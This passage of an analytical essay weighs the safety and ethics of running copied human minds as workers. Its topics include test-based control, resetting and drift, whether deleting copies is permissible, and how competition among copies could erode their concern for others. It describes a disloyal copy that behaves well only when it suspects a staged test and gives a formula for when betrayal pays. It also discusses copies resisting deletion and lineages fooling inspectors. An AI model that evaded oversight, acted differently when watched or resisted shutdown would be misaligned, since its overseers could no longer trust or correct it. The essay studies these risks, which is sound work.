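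Shared flaws can also make copies fail together. An average failure rate of 0.1% could mean that 1,000 copies out of a million fail separately, or that there is a one in 1,000 chance of all million failing together, perhaps because the same piece of news reached them all. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests having several systems with slightly different backgrounds judge each decision and taking the majority view. If each of three copies independently fails 0.1% of the time, at least two will fail together about three times in a million. If they fail because of something they have in common, voting doesn't reduce the failure rate. Copies of three unrelated people would make a better panel, but their owners would have to know the motives of all three people.

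### When a copy suspects a test

An emulation remembers what its original knew. If the original agreed to the scan, the copy will wake up expecting tests, and it may remember reading about Shulman's procedure.

Suppose a disloyal copy thinks there is a probability $q$ that its situation is staged. It gains $G$ if it betrays its owners in a real situation and loses $L$ if it does so in a test. Betrayal is worthwhile for it only if

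$$(1-q)\,G > q\,L.$$

If testers stage a certain crisis 999 times for every time it really happens, and the copy cannot tell the difference, it should put $q$, the probability that it is being tested, at 99.9%. It will then betray its owners only if the gain from a real betrayal is more than 999 times the loss from being caught in a test. This gives the owners some protection even from a copy with bad motives, since it will also behave well in the real crisis. But its good behavior is evidence of caution more than of loyalty. A copy that expects to be deleted within the hour anyway may also feel it has little to lose, which weakens the threat.

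The protection ends when the copy meets something that testers could not have staged. *AGI and Lock-in* is fairly optimistic about this, because testers at least as capable as the copy should be able to find and remove the clues it would notice. With good enough inspection tools, they might even make a copy believe that it was not in a test. But the report concedes that some situations, especially long ones, would take too many resources to simulate, and that others are easy to recognize but practically impossible to produce, such as being shown the factors of an enormous number. A human copy that had run a real ministry for ten years could reasonably conclude, without any such proof, that nobody would have gone to so much trouble for a test.

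Short runs remove that clue, because a copy that runs for an hour never accumulates ten years of evidence. The report's other remedy is to supervise a copy closely during events that testers could not have rehearsed, which are likely to be the most important events for a copy with great power.

### What resetting costs

A copy reset to its saved state every hour does not drift, because it does not learn. Many jobs can be split into hour-long tasks, but research, negotiation and government mostly cannot. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that constantly resetting every system would leave an institution unable to act competently.

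Copies could leave notes for their successors. If each copy ran for eight hours and spent two of them reading notes, it would lose a quarter of its time to catching up, and much of what an expert knows never gets into notes. The notes could also carry drift from one run to the next. A copy that had become slightly resentful would write a slightly resentful summary, which would influence its successor from the start.

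For longer jobs, Shulman proposes letting a copy learn what it needs, saving its new state, and starting further copies from that state. But the new state includes experience that the original tests did not cover. If the copy spent 200 hours studying a subject, somebody would have to check whether this changed anything besides its knowledge. Another 3,000 one-hour trials would cost $60 million to $240 million at the memo's prices, and every new specialty would require the same spending again. Even then, one-hour trials show little about how a copy will behave in its third month. Owners under pressure would be tempted to assume that a small update was harmless.

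*AGI and Lock-in* proposes a compromise for research and engineering. Some copies work on a problem for a long time, while others that have spent much less time on it must approve each new idea or design. The approving copies will not always understand what they approve, but they only have to block disasters, which is easier than judging quality. In weapons research or AI design, however, a disaster may look like an ordinary technical choice to someone who has not followed the work.

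Resetting can also preserve an outlook for too long. An emulation reset in 2090 to a state saved in 2050 would know only what its briefing covered of the past 40 years. It might be loyal to a government that had since become corrupt, or to a party that no longer existed.

### Keeping the original as a judge

*AGI and Lock-in* describes a scheme in which an institution could let the workers keep learning, instead of resetting them, and keep the original saved state as a reference. When a difficult or important decision comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy from that state, explains the situation, and asks for a judgment. Only the explanation could have caused this copy to drift. To limit that effect, the institution can start several copies, give each the same evidence in a different order or with a different summary, and let them discuss the result.

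The original can also help to find drift in its successors. Disagreement alone doesn't prove drift, because someone who has learned a lot ought to change some opinions. The report suggests three warning signs. The first is that an experienced copy wants something that plainly contradicts values the original stated clearly. The second is that the original hears a fair summary of the experienced copy's plans and is sure that the plans break a rule it never wanted broken. The third is that copies reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they heard the arguments.

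This takes fewer resources than resetting everyone, and it lets the workers become good at their jobs. However, it works only if the summaries are reliable. The experienced copies are best placed to write them because they know the subject best, but they are also the ones under suspicion. Asking fresh copies to question them directly would help. But a fresh copy that studied the matter long enough to catch every omission would have absorbed much of the experience that may have changed the others.

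The second warning sign also doesn't reliably distinguish corruption from moral progress. A conscientious man saved in 1850 might have heard a fair summary of women's suffrage and felt certain that his successors had gone wrong. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that its methods would suppress changes that come from reflection as well as unwanted ones, and that a sufficiently cautious institution could even halt philosophical inquiry to avoid such changes. A judge with fixed opinions may be a reasonable precaution for a research project of a few years, but the longer the arrangement lasts, the more its owners rely on the person they chose having been right to begin with.

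## Whether testing and deleting copies is permissible

The measures that would make an emulation trustworthy include staging crises to test it, inspecting its thoughts, confining it and deleting it. Doing the same to a human volunteer would be a serious crime. Whether a laboratory may do these things to an emulation depends mainly on whether the emulation has experiences and what it loses by being deleted.

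### Whether an emulation can be wronged

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a precaution for doubtful cases, which BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes. We should assume that an emulation may have whatever kind of mind its original had, and treat it accordingly. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg expects no agreement on whether software can suffer, but hopes to learn something by asking a human emulation whether it is in pain. The answer may tell us less than he hopes, because a faithful copy would reproduce whatever makes the original say it is in pain, and so would say the same whether or not it felt anything.

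Philosophers disagree about whether software can be conscious. In a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, 39% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% rejected it. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. If so, a copy with a person's psychology has much the same moral claims as the person, whatever hardware it runs on.

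By contrast, Belrose (2026), a former AI researcher, argues in *AIs are not people* that software cannot be conscious because people can copy, reset and repeat it, whereas a living thing organizes itself and accumulates experiences that nothing can undo. Belrose also thinks that whether something is conscious depends partly on its history, as whether a banknote is real or forged does. If Belrose is right, the ability to copy, reset and repeat an emulation both allows thorough testing and makes that testing harmless.

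The argument from history is weaker against emulations than against chatbots, because a scan copies a pattern that grew in a living body. The argument from resetting would imply that if doctors learned to return a patient's brain to last night's state, the patient had felt nothing all day, which is a strange conclusion. Belrose could answer that the patient's brain would still not be a program, but then programs would lack consciousness because they are programs, whether or not they can be reset.

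*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes models that share only a mathematical structure with the brain from duplicates governed by the same physical processes. Someone who thinks those processes matter for consciousness could take a middle position, denying that an emulation on ordinary chips is conscious but accepting that one on brain-like hardware might be.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, think it reasonable to give a human-like emulation at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having moral interests. They think it unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that its interests matter as much as an ordinary person's. The copies are so alike that probably either all of them matter that much or none do, so even at 1%, a laboratory that tested and deleted 3,000 copies would run a 1% risk of wronging 3,000 people. Bradley and Saad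 point out that nobody would let an airline take a risk of that size with its passengers.

### What deletion takes away

Even if an emulation is conscious, deleting it may not be as bad as killing a person. Shulman draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is "psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right cause". Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, and continuity means overlapping chains of those links. On some such views, deleting a copy and starting another from last night's saved state is no worse than waking up with no memory of a night of drinking. Sandberg speaks of "partial deaths", in which an emulation loses only what has happened since its last backup.

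How much harm deletion does depends greatly on which view is right. Suppose owners run a million copies for an hour each and then delete them. If each deletion is a death, a million people die. If each is the loss of an hour's memory, nobody loses more than an hour, and the total loss is a million hours, or about 114 years of experience.

The comparison with drinking isn't exact, though, because a drinker's character and plans last through the night even if the memories don't, and they link the person at midnight to the person at breakfast. A deleted copy passes nothing on to its replacement, which gets its character from the saved state, just as it would have if the deleted copy had never run. The missing link is harmless only if psychological similarity is enough for survival. The loss also grows with time, so deleting a copy that has spent ten years in a test environment is much harder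 to excuse than deleting one after an hour.

Shulman found some support in a 2009 survey about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveler's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more philosophers thought the traveler would survive than die. The table lists those figures, from *Who Are You?*, beside results from the 2020 survey, which also included a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation.

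| Question | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36.1% | 31.1% | 32.6% |
| Teletransporter, 2020 | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading, 2020 | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

The results from the two years are not directly comparable, because the later survey covered many more departments and its percentages leave out people who skipped the question. The question in both surveys was also about whether the original survives, which is different from whether one copy survives in another. Someone who thinks uploading kills the original may believe that the emulation has no mind, or that it is a new person, in which case deleting it ends that person's life. The 54% who answered "death" is therefore not evidence that copies may be freely deleted.

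Laboratories could pause and store copies instead of deleting them. At 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes each, 3,000 test copies would fill about 4 to 8 exabytes, far less than the 2,000 or more exabytes of images needed to map one human brain. Storing a million working copies every day would add 1,300 to 2,600 exabytes daily, roughly as much as the images for another brain. Bradley and Saad ask what would stop someone from eventually destroying the backups. A stored copy that nobody ever restarts is also not obviously better off than a deleted one.

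### Ten ways to wrong an emulation

Bradley and Saad's main example is Emma, an emulation that a fictional company builds in 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. She starts as an average of many brains and runs for the equivalent of several million years before she can think coherently. The company then repeatedly tests her, erases her memory and adjusts her. Bradley and Saad use Emma to identify ten possible wrongs that a laboratory would have to avoid or justify, not to predict what will happen. The table compares her treatment with what a faithful copy of one chosen person would face if owners tested and reset it as Shulman describes.

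| Possible wrong | What the company does to Emma | A tested and reset copy of one person |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Makes her for its own purposes, foreseeing the harm | Applies, unless the original's consent carries over |
| Destruction | Deletes many versions of her | Applies at the end of every run |
| Suffering | Uses fear and stress to remove unwanted thoughts | Applies in stressful tests |
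| Deception | Stages false escapes and false releases | Applies, since staged tests need it |
| Brainwashing | Erases beliefs that conflict with its aims | Avoidable if owners only select among states |
| Surveillance | Monitors her thoughts, usually in secret | Applies, since inspection needs it |
| Exploitation | Sells her labor without fair pay | Depends on the terms of work |
| Confinement | Keeps her in a secure virtual world | Applies at least during testing |
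| Stunting | Limits her abilities and her power to change herself | Applies in part, since resets prevent learning |
| Disenfranchisement | Gives her no say in the rules she lives under | Depends on the law |

Copying one person avoids some of what happens to Emma. Nobody has to train good values into the copy, and it does not spend millions of years in confusion. But destruction, deception and surveillance are central to the procedure. Bradley and Saad add that a laboratory would have to show that it was not harming the copy in ways nobody had thought of, including ways no human could experience. A more human mind is less likely to suffer such alien harms but more likely to be capable of suffering familiar ones.

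Owners might try to compensate copies with pleasant lives, but Bradley and Saad argue that a favor does not normally cancel a wrong, and that a good life for later copies does nothing for those deleted earlier. The owners also cannot easily plead self-defense, since they created the danger by making the emulation.

A better defense is that releasing untested emulations could be catastrophic for everyone. Bradley and Saad are suspicious of this defense because people have often harmed outsiders in the name of a greater good. If every company mistreats its emulations for fear that a less scrupulous rival will win, the companies create the race they fear. Bradley and Saad would delay such systems until somebody resolves these problems, though they do not think an ethical approach is impossible. The defense also assumes that somebody has to build emulations. It has some force if the alternative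 is a more dangerous kind of AI, but very little if developers could simply wait.

### Flawed copies and emulated animals

Researchers will probably make damaged human copies before anyone makes a healthy one. Sandberg thinks they would have a duty to care for the damaged copies. If it would be wrong to let a human in the same condition die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. Laboratories could end up with many emulation "patients" that use a lot of resources, teach engineers nothing more and have no realistic chance of a cure. At $20,000 an hour, the lower running cost in the 2026 memo, each would cost about $175 million a year. Sandberg leaves open whether researchers could store a damaged copy and try again. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* describes a talk in which Sandberg said some copies might be unable to say what they wanted.

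The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Sandberg cited in the talk, goes further and opposes building conscious software at all. Metzinger compares it to engineering infants with mental disabilities to study them, and notes that the first conscious machines would have no representative on any ethics committee.

Practicing on animals would reduce the number of damaged human copies, but it raises some of the same ethical problems for the animals. Sandberg suggests giving emulated mice virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. That is humane, but it makes the mice worse tests of the method. Aversion to pain is one of the inborn drives that a copy has to reproduce, and a mouse that feels no pain can't show whether an emulation learns from pain as it should. Accurate animal emulations would probably also require experiments on living animals first.

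### Consent before the scan

One answer is to copy only people who have read a full description of the tests, including the deletions, and agreed to them. Emma's makers don't have this option, because the process they would need her to consent to also shapes her willingness to consent. The scan would need consent too, since it destroys the brain. Sandberg likens scanning to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

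But the copy lives with the consequences. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) compares an emulation to a small child because its survival depends on whoever controls its hardware. It may remain that dependent forever, despite having an adult's mind. Unlike airline passengers, who choose to trust others with their lives, an emulation cannot accept or refuse this dependence before it exists. For Chomanski, whether creating it is permissible depends on how far we can expect others not to exploit its dependence.

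One reply is that a copied adult, unlike a child, remembers choosing. If psychological continuity is what matters, the copy is like someone who made a promise yesterday. Otherwise, a different person consented on its behalf. Even if the consent counts as the copy's own, volunteers in medical trials can normally change their minds and leave. If 1% of 3,000 test copies decided they wanted to go on living, running those 30 at human speed would cost about $5 billion a year. Pausing them would cost much less but would not grant their wish.

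Consent also interferes with the tests, because a copy that remembers agreeing to be deceived is harder to deceive. Removing that memory would make the test more convincing but the consent less meaningful.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if the AI can give it. They do not think consent is enough, because someone might engineer an AI to give it. An unusually compliant individual might also copy itself into a huge exploited underclass because employers want compliant workers.

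### The people who would agree

If owners copy only people who accept deletion, they also select for whatever makes those people accept it. Shulman mentions several possible reasons. Some people may believe they survive in their other copies. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies could continue her life's work. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might agree to be replaced by a copy that would do more good.

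These reasons have different implications for safety. A belief about personal identity need not affect how kind someone is. But a person who regards their own deletion as trivial might think the same about deleting others, which would be dangerous in an emulation with authority over copies of other people. The soldier's devotion is only as good as the cause, and someone who readily sacrifices her own life for it may be too ready to sacrifice other people's.

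A little evidence links enthusiasm for uploading to unattractive traits. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, found that people who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain, were more likely to approve of the technology. But people who approve of uploading may not volunteer for a scan that destroys their brain, let alone for a million deletions. Owners could try to screen out manipulative volunteers, but manipulative people are likely to be good at passing interviews.

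Owners could instead choose someone for their character and then shape the copies to accept deletion. Bradley and Saad doubt this would make the treatment acceptable, since people should be able to reflect on their values and change them. It would also alter the motives that person was chosen for.

### What the answer means for safety

A society that forbids these measures loses some of the evidence meant to show that emulations are trustworthy. If its laws allowed far fewer trials, a clean record would be much weaker evidence. If copies could not be deleted, their values would have time to drift, and without secret inspection, owners would have to rely more on what copies say and do. The society could still use the original person's record and any tests that copies freely accepted, and it could give copies little power.

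Permitting the measures also creates a safety risk, because it gives emulations a reason to act against their makers. Shulman expects copies that care about their own survival to want to escape deletion. If a faithful copy of a kind person learned that its owners had deleted thousands of people much like itself, it might also feel morally obliged to stop them for the sake of others. Tests that removed every copy willing to resist for that reason would favor copies that cared less about other people or were better at hiding their thoughts.

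Better treatment could therefore make emulations safer. A copy whose owners promised it a life after its work would have a future to protect, unlike one awaiting deletion. But the promise would have to be credible, and keeping it for even one copy could cost $175 million a year.

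## How competition among copies could change their values

Copies of ruthless people could come to outnumber other copies even if no copy's values changed, which is why Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted help from evolutionary theorists.

Natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some kinds of individual leave more offspring than others. These conditions do not require genes, and copied minds would meet all three unless somebody prevented it.

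Emulations would vary first because they were scanned from different people. Copying errors would add little variation, since engineers can check that a copy is identical before running it. But Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that emulations would also learn, mature, pick up ideas from one another and install new abilities, and nobody could fully predict the combined effects.

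Inheritance would be much stronger among copies than in biology. A child gets half of each parent's genes and none of their memories, whereas a copy gets everything, including what its parent learned that morning. A change in one person's values, which would normally end with that person's death, could therefore pass to a million descendants.

A copy needs no childhood or schooling and can start work at once, so the number of copies of a person would depend mainly on how much hardware anyone will pay for.

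### Hanson's economics of copying

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer who has no particular wish to be copied but would agree to it if the copy's life seemed worth living. The copy could borrow money for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. As long as contract lawyers earn more than the least she would accept, another copy is worth making, but each one adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage. A few people who reason this way are enough to bring the profession's wage down to about the lowest that any of them will accept, and by then a large fraction of all contract lawyers may be copies of one person.

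Hanson says copying could stop at either of two limits: when wages fall so low that no capable person would want to create another copy, or when they fall so low that a copy could not pay for its own computing. If people's values stayed as they are now, copying would stop at the first limit. Hanson expects selection to remove that limit, because each fall in wages leaves more of the work to people who value life even when it is hard. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out capable candidates with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay.

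Hanson expects selection to eventually favor lineages that get the highest long-term return on what they invest in copies, skills and even leisure, if rest makes them work better. People who simply love copying themselves would become numerous for a while, then lose out because they had spent their wealth badly. The winning lineages would give up spending that does not pay for itself, lose most of their interest in raising children, and care little about the end of an unsuccessful copy.

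Some of these changes might be only superficial at first. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The next step in evolution?* (2010), Hanson imagines investors making trillions of copies of a few dozen people and choosing among trillions of ways to tweak each one. He expects most of the early adaptation to come from "strong delusory self-control" and only some from real changes in what people want. An employer might then mistake a worker who is suppressing their discontent for a contented one.

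In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 people have emulations competing for jobs and engineers know 1,000 useful tweaks. Most wages would go to the copies of just 1,000 people. The wage level matters for motives, because a copy can help others only if it has something left over. In a 2016 review of the book, also titled *The Age of Em*, Bayesian Investor asks whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%. A copy would have a third of its income left over at 50%, but almost none at 1%.

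Hanson expects the workers he describes to be conscientious and agreeable, and less prone to lying and crime than people today, partly because most would be mentally over 50. These traits would make them good colleagues, but they could have them without caring about biological humans, who in this economy can no longer earn wages and have little to offer beyond what they already own.

Hanson's forecast depends on several assumptions. In a passage from his book that Econlib quotes, he assumed that enough emulations would be willing to copy themselves and that they would not have organized to avoid competing with one another. He also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrived, which already looks very unlikely in 2026. If other software could do the same jobs more cheaply, emulations would also have to compete with it for hardware,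 which could put even more pressure on them.

### How fast a small advantage spreads

When wages barely cover the cost of running a copy, small differences in productivity determine which copies survive. Shulman notes that a lineage with a modest advantage can outbid other lineages for hardware until they can no longer afford to keep running.

Suppose a lineage makes up a share $p$ of all copies, and in each round of copying it grows by a fraction $s$ more than everyone else. Its odds, $p/(1-p)$, are then multiplied by $1+s$ every round. If it starts at one in a million, its odds are 1 to 999,999, and it reaches half the population after $n$ rounds, where

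$$(1+s)^n = 999{,}999, \quad\text{or}\quad n = \frac{\ln 999{,}999}{\ln(1+s)}.$$

With an advantage of 1%, this takes about 1,390 rounds, or 58 days if a round takes an hour.

| Advantage per round | Rounds from one in a million to half | Time with hourly rounds | Time with monthly rounds | Part of the hourly time spent going from 1% to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13,800 | 1.6 years | 1,150 years | 192 days |
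| 1% | 1,390 | 58 days | 116 years | 19 days |
| 10% | 145 | 6 days | 12 years | 2 days |

Hourly rounds are possible if owners run copies for an hour, delete them, and then decide again whose copies should use the hardware. Longer contracts would slow the process, so the length of a round matters as much as the size of the advantage. If a law made owners keep each copy running for a month, a change that takes 58 days with hourly rounds would take more than a century.

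A lineage with a 1% advantage spends about two-thirds of the time it takes to reach half the population below 1%, where few people would notice it. It then grows from 1% to half in only 19 days.

The calculation leaves out luck. In a simple biological model, a single new mutant with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of establishing itself, because it will probably die out while it is still rare. A lineage of emulations is harder to lose, since its owner can restart it from a file. The calculation also assumes that the advantage stays the same, but it may shrink as the lineage grows. Hanson observes that a large family of similar copies may do badly in work that needs diverse ideas. Such a lineage might come to dominate contract law, for example, but not research.

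### Why resetting copies is not enough

Resetting each copy to a saved state keeps its values from drifting, but does not stop selection among the people who were copied. The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, separates drift from selection. It applies to learning and culture as well as to genes, according to *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics*, so it can also describe copied minds.

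In words, the change in a trait's average value has two parts. One is the covariance between the trait and fitness, which measures how far individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. This is selection. The other is the average difference between parents and their offspring, giving more weight to parents with more offspring. This is called transmission, and for emulations it includes value drift. In symbols,

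$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

Here $z$ is the trait, $w$ is fitness (the number of copies an individual leaves in the next round), $\Delta z$ is the difference in the trait between an individual and its descendants, and a bar means an average over the population.

Take two lineages of equal size. Members of one care about outsiders ($z=1$) and have a fitness of 1.0. Members of the other do not care ($z=0$) and have a fitness of 1.1, perhaps because they accept profitable contracts that the caring copies refuse. Average fitness is 1.05. If owners reset every copy, $\Delta z$ is zero and only selection remains:

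$$\operatorname{Cov}(w,z) = 0.5 \times 1.0 - 1.05 \times 0.5 = -0.025, \qquad \Delta\bar{z} = \frac{-0.025}{1.05} \approx -0.024.$$

The share of caring copies falls from 50% to 47.6% after one round, to about 28% after ten, and to below 1% after fifty, although no individual copy has changed its mind.

Suppose owners stop resetting the copies, and each caring copy loses 2% of its concern for outsiders each round. The transmission term is then $0.5 \times 1.0 \times (-0.02) = -0.01$, and the average falls to 46.7% instead of 47.6%. In this example, resetting would prevent less than a third of the decline.

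If every copy comes from the same saved state, $z$ does not vary, so the covariance is zero and selection has no effect. A single laboratory running copies of one trusted researcher could therefore avoid the problem for a while. But variation returns if the laboratory trains many copies in different ways and keeps the most productive one as its new template, as in Shulman's scheme for improving workers. If that copy happens to be a little more ruthless, every later copy will be too.

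We cannot use the equation to find out whether caring reduces fitness, because it is an identity, as *Price's equation made clear* explains. It follows from the definitions and makes no prediction. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* adds that the covariance may be different in the next generation. If customers paid more for workers they could trust, caring copies might have higher fitness, and selection would make the population kinder. That is most likely where the people who benefit from kindness also pay for it.

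### Bostrom's warning

Bostrom argues that evolution's past success in producing better forms of life is weak evidence that we can rely on it to keep doing so, because we would see that success even if life nearly always failed. If life on 99.9% of planets died out before intelligent life evolved, we would still find ourselves on one of the remaining planets.

In one scenario, emulations begin to rent skills from specialists. They first stop doing their own arithmetic, then pay a language module to put their thoughts into words, and finally let an executive module run their personal lives. Emulations that still do these things themselves lose out to cheaper competitors. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced economy in which nobody is conscious. In a second scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive work, because humor, love, art and play no longer help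 them reproduce.

Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as ways to show off, like a peacock's tail. Emulations do not need to attract mates to reproduce, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly, much as lenders already pay more attention to a bank statement than to an expensive watch.

Bostrom calls beings who keep these valued traits "eudaemonic". In his view, the outcome could be a disaster even if their numbers stayed constant, because others might take nearly all the space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic beings could have used for something worthwhile. Concern for other people is at risk for the same reason as play, if it uses more resources than it brings in.

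He considers two ways to avoid this outcome. One is to prevent fitness-maximizing types from arising. He rejects this as a main strategy because some people alive today would happily copy themselves without limit and give up their leisure to do it, and there is no ethical way to remove them. The other is to change what society rewards, so that eudaemonic types reproduce at least as well as their rivals in some part of the economy. For example, governments could tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that remain whole.

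Private generosity would probably not be enough to ensure that eudaemonic minds exist in the distant future. Millions of people might want this, but each would know that their contribution made almost no difference and might leave it to others. More productive rivals might also steal from the eudaemonic minds or gain control of the government.

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or even a self-enforcing moral code. If only one country protected eudaemonic minds, it would be less productive than its rivals and would eventually fall behind or abandon the policy. It might abandon the policy early because it could foresee this outcome.

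Bostrom argues that we have no good reason to be confident that competition won't destroy what we value, but he does not claim that it will. He also warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

### Whether the loss is likely, and whether to prevent it

In some ways Hanson's long-term forecast is bleaker than Bostrom's. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he predicts that after enough evolution our descendants will know, consciously and in the abstract, that they value having more descendants. A world government that decided who could reproduce would not prevent this, because selection would then favor those best at winning its approval. The only way he sees to avoid this outcome is to stop evolution almost completely. That would require a government over the whole civilization and might cause the civilization to decay, and he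 does not think it would be worth it.

Hanson is more reassuring about the early years, though he offers no assurances about the long term. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander predicted that employers would strip emulations of their sexual desire, leisure and wandering thoughts until they were no longer really human. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that these traits have uses. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love helps people maintain relationships. He therefore thinks competition would be more likely to lead to new uses for such traits than to eliminate them.

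Hanson's argument is a good reason to expect that early emulated workers would still be recognizably human. It gives less reason to expect them to be kind, because the traits he defends survive by being useful to the worker, and kindness toward people who can never repay it is not useful in that way.

Koene, in *Embracing competitive developments*, accepts competition as permanent and looks for a way to survive it. Any thinking being that lasts must have a system of rewards that keeps it interested in survival. If it loses that system, it may become passive or lose out to others. But people care more about the survival of their patterns of thought than about their genes. Emulation would give them access to every operation of their own minds, so they could experiment gradually and even change what they find rewarding, as long as they still acted to survive.

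Koene's plan could preserve minds that resemble ours. It treats emulation as a way to adapt, while Bostrom treats it mainly as a source of pressure. The plan would ensure that some mental patterns survive, but it doesn't determine which ones, and letting people edit their own rewards adds variation. If some people use this ability to become kinder and others to become more competitive, the more competitive people may leave more copies.

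*Ems Evolve*, a 2017 essay on the blog Bayesian Investor, argues that the urgency of the problem depends on how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to keep whatever we value. If scanning destroyed something essential, such as consciousness, the copies would have an enormous advantage over biological people, and any ban would have to be strict and early. If an altered emulation were only slightly more efficient than an ordinary one, the fastest emulations would have plenty of time to respond. Society could tolerate a minority of 1% or 2% breaking the rules, much as it tolerates some crime, and suppress it only if it grew.

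The table above partly supports this. With hourly rounds, copies with a 1% advantage grow from 1% of the population to half in 19 days. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those days as 52 years, but a human legislature might not have time to hold a hearing. The plan therefore relies on fast emulations to police other emulations and to recognize the loss of what they value. The essay concedes that this loss is much harder to recognize if it happens in many tiny steps that each seem worthwhile.

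The essay treats endless work as a lesser concern because engineers might design minds that enjoy it. Storing the instructions for valuing fun would take very few resources compared with running an intelligent mind. But even a tiny disadvantage can matter after enough rounds of copying, so some coordination might still be necessary. Agreement would be easier if following the rule took almost no resources.

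A singleton may not be the only protection. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation among separate powers, or a strong advantage for defense over attack. With a strong enough defense, a community could live as it liked without losing its territory to more efficient neighbors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers could not reach them.

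Assadi uses these conditions to set a lower limit on the risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no world government forms, a 50% chance that cooperation then fails too, and a 50% chance that defense then has no strong advantage. If competition decides the future whenever all three are missing, the probability that it does so is at least $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, leaving aside extinction and takeover by AI. The inputs are only illustrative, but one would have to be very confident about at least one of the three to consider the risk negligible.

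Assadi also mentions that a group with unusual values might compete as hard as anyone else for now and act on those values once it was safe. Caring copies that did this would have the same fitness as the rest, so selection would not reduce their share. But they would have to postpone nearly all their kindness, perhaps for a very long time, and meanwhile accept the contracts that kind people refuse. Biological humans who needed help during that period would not get it.

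### Remedies and the conditions they attack

A remedy can work by weakening any of the conditions for selection. The table shows the effect of four remedies on the example of a caring lineage with fitness 1.0 and an uncaring one with fitness 1.1.

| Remedy | What it changes | Effect in the example | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on copying | Unequal reproduction | With equal quotas, both lineages stay at 50% once they fill them | Lineages can still differ in speed and wealth |
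| Limits on alteration | Variation | No new type appears, but the caring share still falls | People already differ |
| Income not tied to output | The need to compete in order to survive | The caring lineage survives, but its share can still fall | The money runs out if every new copy can claim it |
| Changed rewards | Which traits reproduce best | A levy of about 4.5% on the uncaring lineage, paid to the caring one, makes them equal | Somebody has to identify who cares |

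Limiting copying is the most direct way to keep competition from changing copies' values. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), Hanson says that the only way to avoid Darwinian selection among emulations would be to severely limit how many copies anyone could have. He is reluctant to impose such limits because they would prevent vast numbers of lives that he thinks would be worth living. His opponent, the bioethicist James Hughes, answers that only people who already exist have rights, and supports controls on reproduction. Both accept that the rules would have to be global because hidden copies would be so profitable.

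A quota on copies would have to limit computing power as well as numbers. Otherwise, a rich lineage could run its permitted thousand copies a thousand times faster than anyone else's and do most of the world's work. The rules would also have to stop owners from filling their quota with the most productive version of a person, or selection would continue within each lineage.

Limits on altering emulations would help prevent the risky changes that Shulman fears competition would force on everyone, and would slow the appearance of new types. But they cannot remove differences between the people first scanned, and a complete ban would have to cover learning and personal growth. Bostrom thinks the resulting fossilized society would be undesirable in itself.

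Hughes also favors a basic income. This would let emulations refuse degrading work and still survive, but Bostrom points out that a guaranteed income would soon bankrupt whoever funded it if copying were unrestricted. A fund that could support 1,000 times the initial number of emulations would be exhausted in ten days if their number doubled every day. Even if the fund itself doubled every two weeks, it would last less than one day longer. Governments could instead pay a fixed sum to each lineage, however many copies it had. That would keep the fund solvent and guarantee every lineage a continued presence, but lineages that also earned wages could still outgrow the rest.

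Changing the rewards could weaken the link between ruthlessness and reproduction. Hughes suggests limiting everyone's working week and requiring emulations to spend at least 30% of their computing time on themselves. If everyone obeyed, those who wanted free time would no longer fall behind by taking it. Taxes and subsidies could protect other traits in the same way, and the taxes need not be high. In the example, the tax that makes the two lineages equal is about 4.5% when half of all copies care about outsiders, but only 0.9% when a tenth do, because each taxpayer then supports fewer people.

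A government can only pay for what it can observe. If it subsidizes donations, it will get lineages that donate just enough to qualify, and if it subsidizes high scores on a test of compassion, it will get lineages that score well whether or not they are compassionate. Inspectors who could read an emulation's reactions directly would be harder to fool, but selection would still favor any lineage that fooled them.

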